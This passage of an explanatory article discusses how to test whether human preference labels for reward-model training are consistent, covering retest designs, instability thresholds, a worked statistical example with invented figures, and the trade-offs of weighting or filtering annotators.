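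The standard Tier 2 design can also miss large changes in individual ratings, because it shows each annotator only one version of a pair and compares the averages. It would have missed the large changes in people's ratings of the two app requests in PluriHarms, where the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. At least some annotators should therefore see both versions, several days apart.

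Leaving interviews until tier 3 also seems wrong. Ten half-hour conversations take only five hours, and they can reveal a problem that thousands of repeats would not. A small team would probably learn more from tier 1 with interviews than from tier 2 without them.

### Deciding what counts as unstable

A choice between A and B either changes or stays the same. On a 100-point scale, a team has to decide how large a change matters, and Ghafouri and colleagues offer three ways to do so:

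1. **Measure ordinary variation.** The team repeats some items with an obvious answer and sets the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average change. If ratings move by 6 points on average with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is between 13.5 and 16 points.
2. **Use a rule of thumb.** On a 100-point scale, a change of up to 15 points counts as consistent, 16–30 as marginal and more than 30 as inconsistent. On a five-point scale, the equivalent changes are up to one point, two points, and three or more.
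3. **Work back from the consequences.** The team asks what change would alter the training data. If it uses ratings only to rank replies, a fall from 90 to 70 makes no difference while the other reply stays at 40.

The third method is best when the team knows how it will use the data. The first can produce a threshold that is too strict, because obvious cases often get ratings near the ends of the scale, where ratings have less room to vary.

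These methods define what counts as a changed answer, but they don't establish how many changed answers make a dataset unfit for training. Nobody has validated a universal cut-off, and Ghafouri and colleagues present their own figures as starting points, "not as universal prescriptions".

Agreement thresholds borrowed from other fields are a poor guide to whether preference data is reliable enough for training. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* sets its most permissive threshold at a kappa of 0.61, which it describes as generally accepted in usability studies. For evenly split choices between two options, that corresponds to retest agreement of about 80%. Applying this threshold would reject comparisons with 70% retest agreement, even though each answer could still have an 82% chance of being correct if the changes between tests are random errors.

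### A worked example with 500 repeats

All the figures in this example are invented. A team has 10,000 comparisons left after sorting, divided equally among explanations, style and emotional support. Each of its 25 annotators judges 400 of them and sees 20 again a week later, which gives 500 repeats in all, or about 167 for each type. The 95% margin of error for retest agreement r measured on n repeats is approximately

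margin = 1.96 × √(r(1−r) / n)

For emotional support, r is 0.55 and n is 167, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 167), or about 8 points.

| Type | Retest agreement | 95% interval | What 1,000 judgements are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 90% | 85–95% | 640–800 clean labels |
| Style | 70% | 63–77% | 160–400 clean labels |
| Emotional support | 55% | 47–63% | 10–100 clean labels |

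The interval for emotional support includes 50%, so the team can't tell these answers from coin flips. The team would need about 780 repeats of this type to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 50%.

The last column applies the earlier formulas for noisy labels and treats the measured retest agreement as exact. The higher figures, 2r − 1 for each judgement, are right if every changed answer is a random error. The lower figures, (2r − 1)², are right if the changes come from comparisons on which people have no preference. Repeating an item once doesn't show which is the case, so the team should plan for the whole range.

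The intervals are probably a little too narrow because they are calculated as if the repeats were independent, although some annotators are more consistent than others. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between annotators, the margins grow by about a quarter, and the 8 points become about 9. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in tests that compare AI models. Accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result.

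Scores for individual annotators are much less certain. Someone who repeats 14 of her 20 answers has retest agreement of 70%, with a margin of 20 points either way, so her true rate could be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 90%, which is excellent. That makes 15–20 repeats far too few to justify excluding anyone, although Ghafouri and colleagues say they are enough to estimate an individual's consistency reliably. If all 25 annotators had a true rate of 70% and the team dropped everyone who scored below 60%, it would lose about three of them by chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 320 repeats per annotator, which is most of the 400 comparisons each one judges.

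A test of 20 repeated items is more useful if the items are easy. Suppose careful annotators give the same answer again 95% of the time when one reply is plainly broken. One of them would match their earlier answers on 14 or fewer of the 20 items only about three times in 10,000, so a score that low is good evidence of carelessness. The test still doesn't show whether the annotator has settled views on harder items.

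### Choosing what to do with each type

The right response depends on which test fails.

| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Answers hold across repeats, swaps and rewordings, and annotators read the criterion alike | Train on the comparisons |
| Answers waver without following the position or the wording | Collect more labels, if the team can afford enough of them |
| Answers follow the position on the screen, or come too quickly | Fix the interface or allow more time |
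| Answers follow the wording, or annotators read the criterion differently | Repair the question |
| Answers stay near chance after repairs | Change the method or leave the items out |

In the example, the team can train on the comparisons of explanations. It should first check whether the longer explanation nearly always wins, because people who share a habit of favoring length can give the same answers when retested.

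The decision on style is less clear-cut. The team would need two to four times as many judgements to get as much information from the style comparisons as from the explanations. The extra judgements may be worth paying for if the swapped and reworded items show no particular problem.

The team could spend the money on new comparisons or on more votes for the existing ones. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items helped when the researchers counted which model won on each item, while more ratings per item helped when they measured average error. Both studies were about evaluating models, so they are only a rough guide to training. But a reward model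 learns from features that many pairs share, which is a reason to favour new comparisons.

The team should stop collecting emotional-support labels and run a small pilot instead. Matching the explanations would take 8 to 64 times as many labels, and the team doesn't know whether there is any preference to find. Suppose the pilot replaces "Which reply is better?" with "Which reply is kinder?" and "Which reply is more practical?", and repeats each question 200 times. If retest agreement rises to 84% for kindness and 80% for practicality, people have fairly steady views about both qualities but had trouble balancing them.

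The team can then put the two qualities in a rubric, but it still has to choose their weights. It could also train the assistant to ask whether the user wants comfort or advice, to avoid imposing one balance on everybody. If the narrower questions also come out near 55%, the team should keep those comparisons out of the reward model. It can write principles for the parts it has a policy on, such as when to mention a crisis line, and leave the rest without a preference label.

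### Filtering and weighting

Filtering removes unreliable judgements, while weighting keeps them but reduces their influence. If a team repeats only 5% of comparisons, it can't use retests to filter individual judgements, because it has just one answer for nearly every comparison. It can still filter or weight by type of task or, with enough repeats, by annotator.

To weight a judgement, the team multiplies its training penalty by a number, usually between 0 and 1. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing this number on consistency, using either the average or the lowest of an annotator's scores on the different tests. An annotator who scores 95% on repeats, 90% on swapped order and 50% on rewordings would have an average of about 78% and a lowest score of 50%. Using the lowest score is risky with few repeats, because the lowest of several uncertain scores will often be low by chance.

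Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, weighted people by their consistency instead of excluding them. Ten participants chose which actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 scenes, and judged 20 of the scenes twice. Each person's weight in a benchmark score was the share of their repeated decisions that stayed the same. The weights were not used in training. The penalty for inconsistency is mild. People selected an average of 2.24 actions out of 5, and someone who selected that many at random would leave about half of their decisions unchanged. Their answers would contain no information, but they would still get a weight of about 0.5, half that of a perfectly consistent participant.

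*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filtered instead, keeping only strong preferences because people had repeated their slight ones less often. By the formulas in the worked example, the slight preferences held roughly 15% to a third of the total information, though the estimate is rough because the five-point scale let people answer "about the same". The difference in consistency could be due to chance, so giving the slight preferences less weight in training would have been safer than dropping them.

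Filtering is easier to defend for the comparisons used to test a model, since an unreliable label can't show whether the model is right. Even after filtering, researchers need to interpret the result carefully. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement on strong preferences, as if that were the limit. If changed answers come from comparisons where people have no real preference, about 74% is the highest accuracy any model could reach. If they are random errors, a model that always predicted people's real preferences would match about 85% of the labels, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

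A team without repeats can try to estimate the weights from the training data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w and models the probability of the recorded label as

½ + (w − ½) × m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the model being trained agrees with the label. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable, so that the few that don't fit stand out. It might help with the explanations in the example, but it would be unsafe for emotional support, where there may be no reliable majority to learn from.

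### Cost, memory and minority views

The most common objection to repeating judgements, that the money could buy new data, is weak at the lightest tier. Adding 500 new judgements to 10,000 would reduce random error by only about 2%, while 500 repeats can reveal that a third of the dataset is close to worthless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing is expensive, and they leave open how much testing a team needs before its data improves noticeably. Tier 3 roughly doubles the cost of annotation, which is hard to justify unless many other people will use the dataset.

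Annotators may also remember their earlier answers, which usually makes them look more consistent than they are. Memory is therefore a more likely explanation for 90% agreement than for 55%. It is much better to repeat items in a separate session than after twenty other items, which may take only twenty minutes. To check for memory effects, a team can repeat half of the items on the same day and the other half after a week. If agreement falls from 92% to 75%, annotators were either remembering their answers or changing their minds, and the result after a week is a better guide to what they will say next month.

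The most serious objection to filtering is that it can remove people with unusual views. Whether it does depends on how the team defines reliability. *RE-PO* (2025) reduces the influence of annotators whose labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning, and the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* gives less weight to comparisons that are "ambiguous or controversial". If a fifth of annotators firmly prefer indirect refusals because bluntness is rude where they grew up, both methods could treat their answers as noise. A retest would count these annotators as reliable because they would give the same answers again.

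Retests are therefore fairer to minorities, but they can still be biased. People who judge in a second language may misread more items and change more answers, and a filter would then remove them because of a fault in the task. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators. This is only mildly reassuring, because their measure can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Before excluding anyone, a team should compare the people it would remove with the people it would keep, and check whether the filter changes which reply wins.
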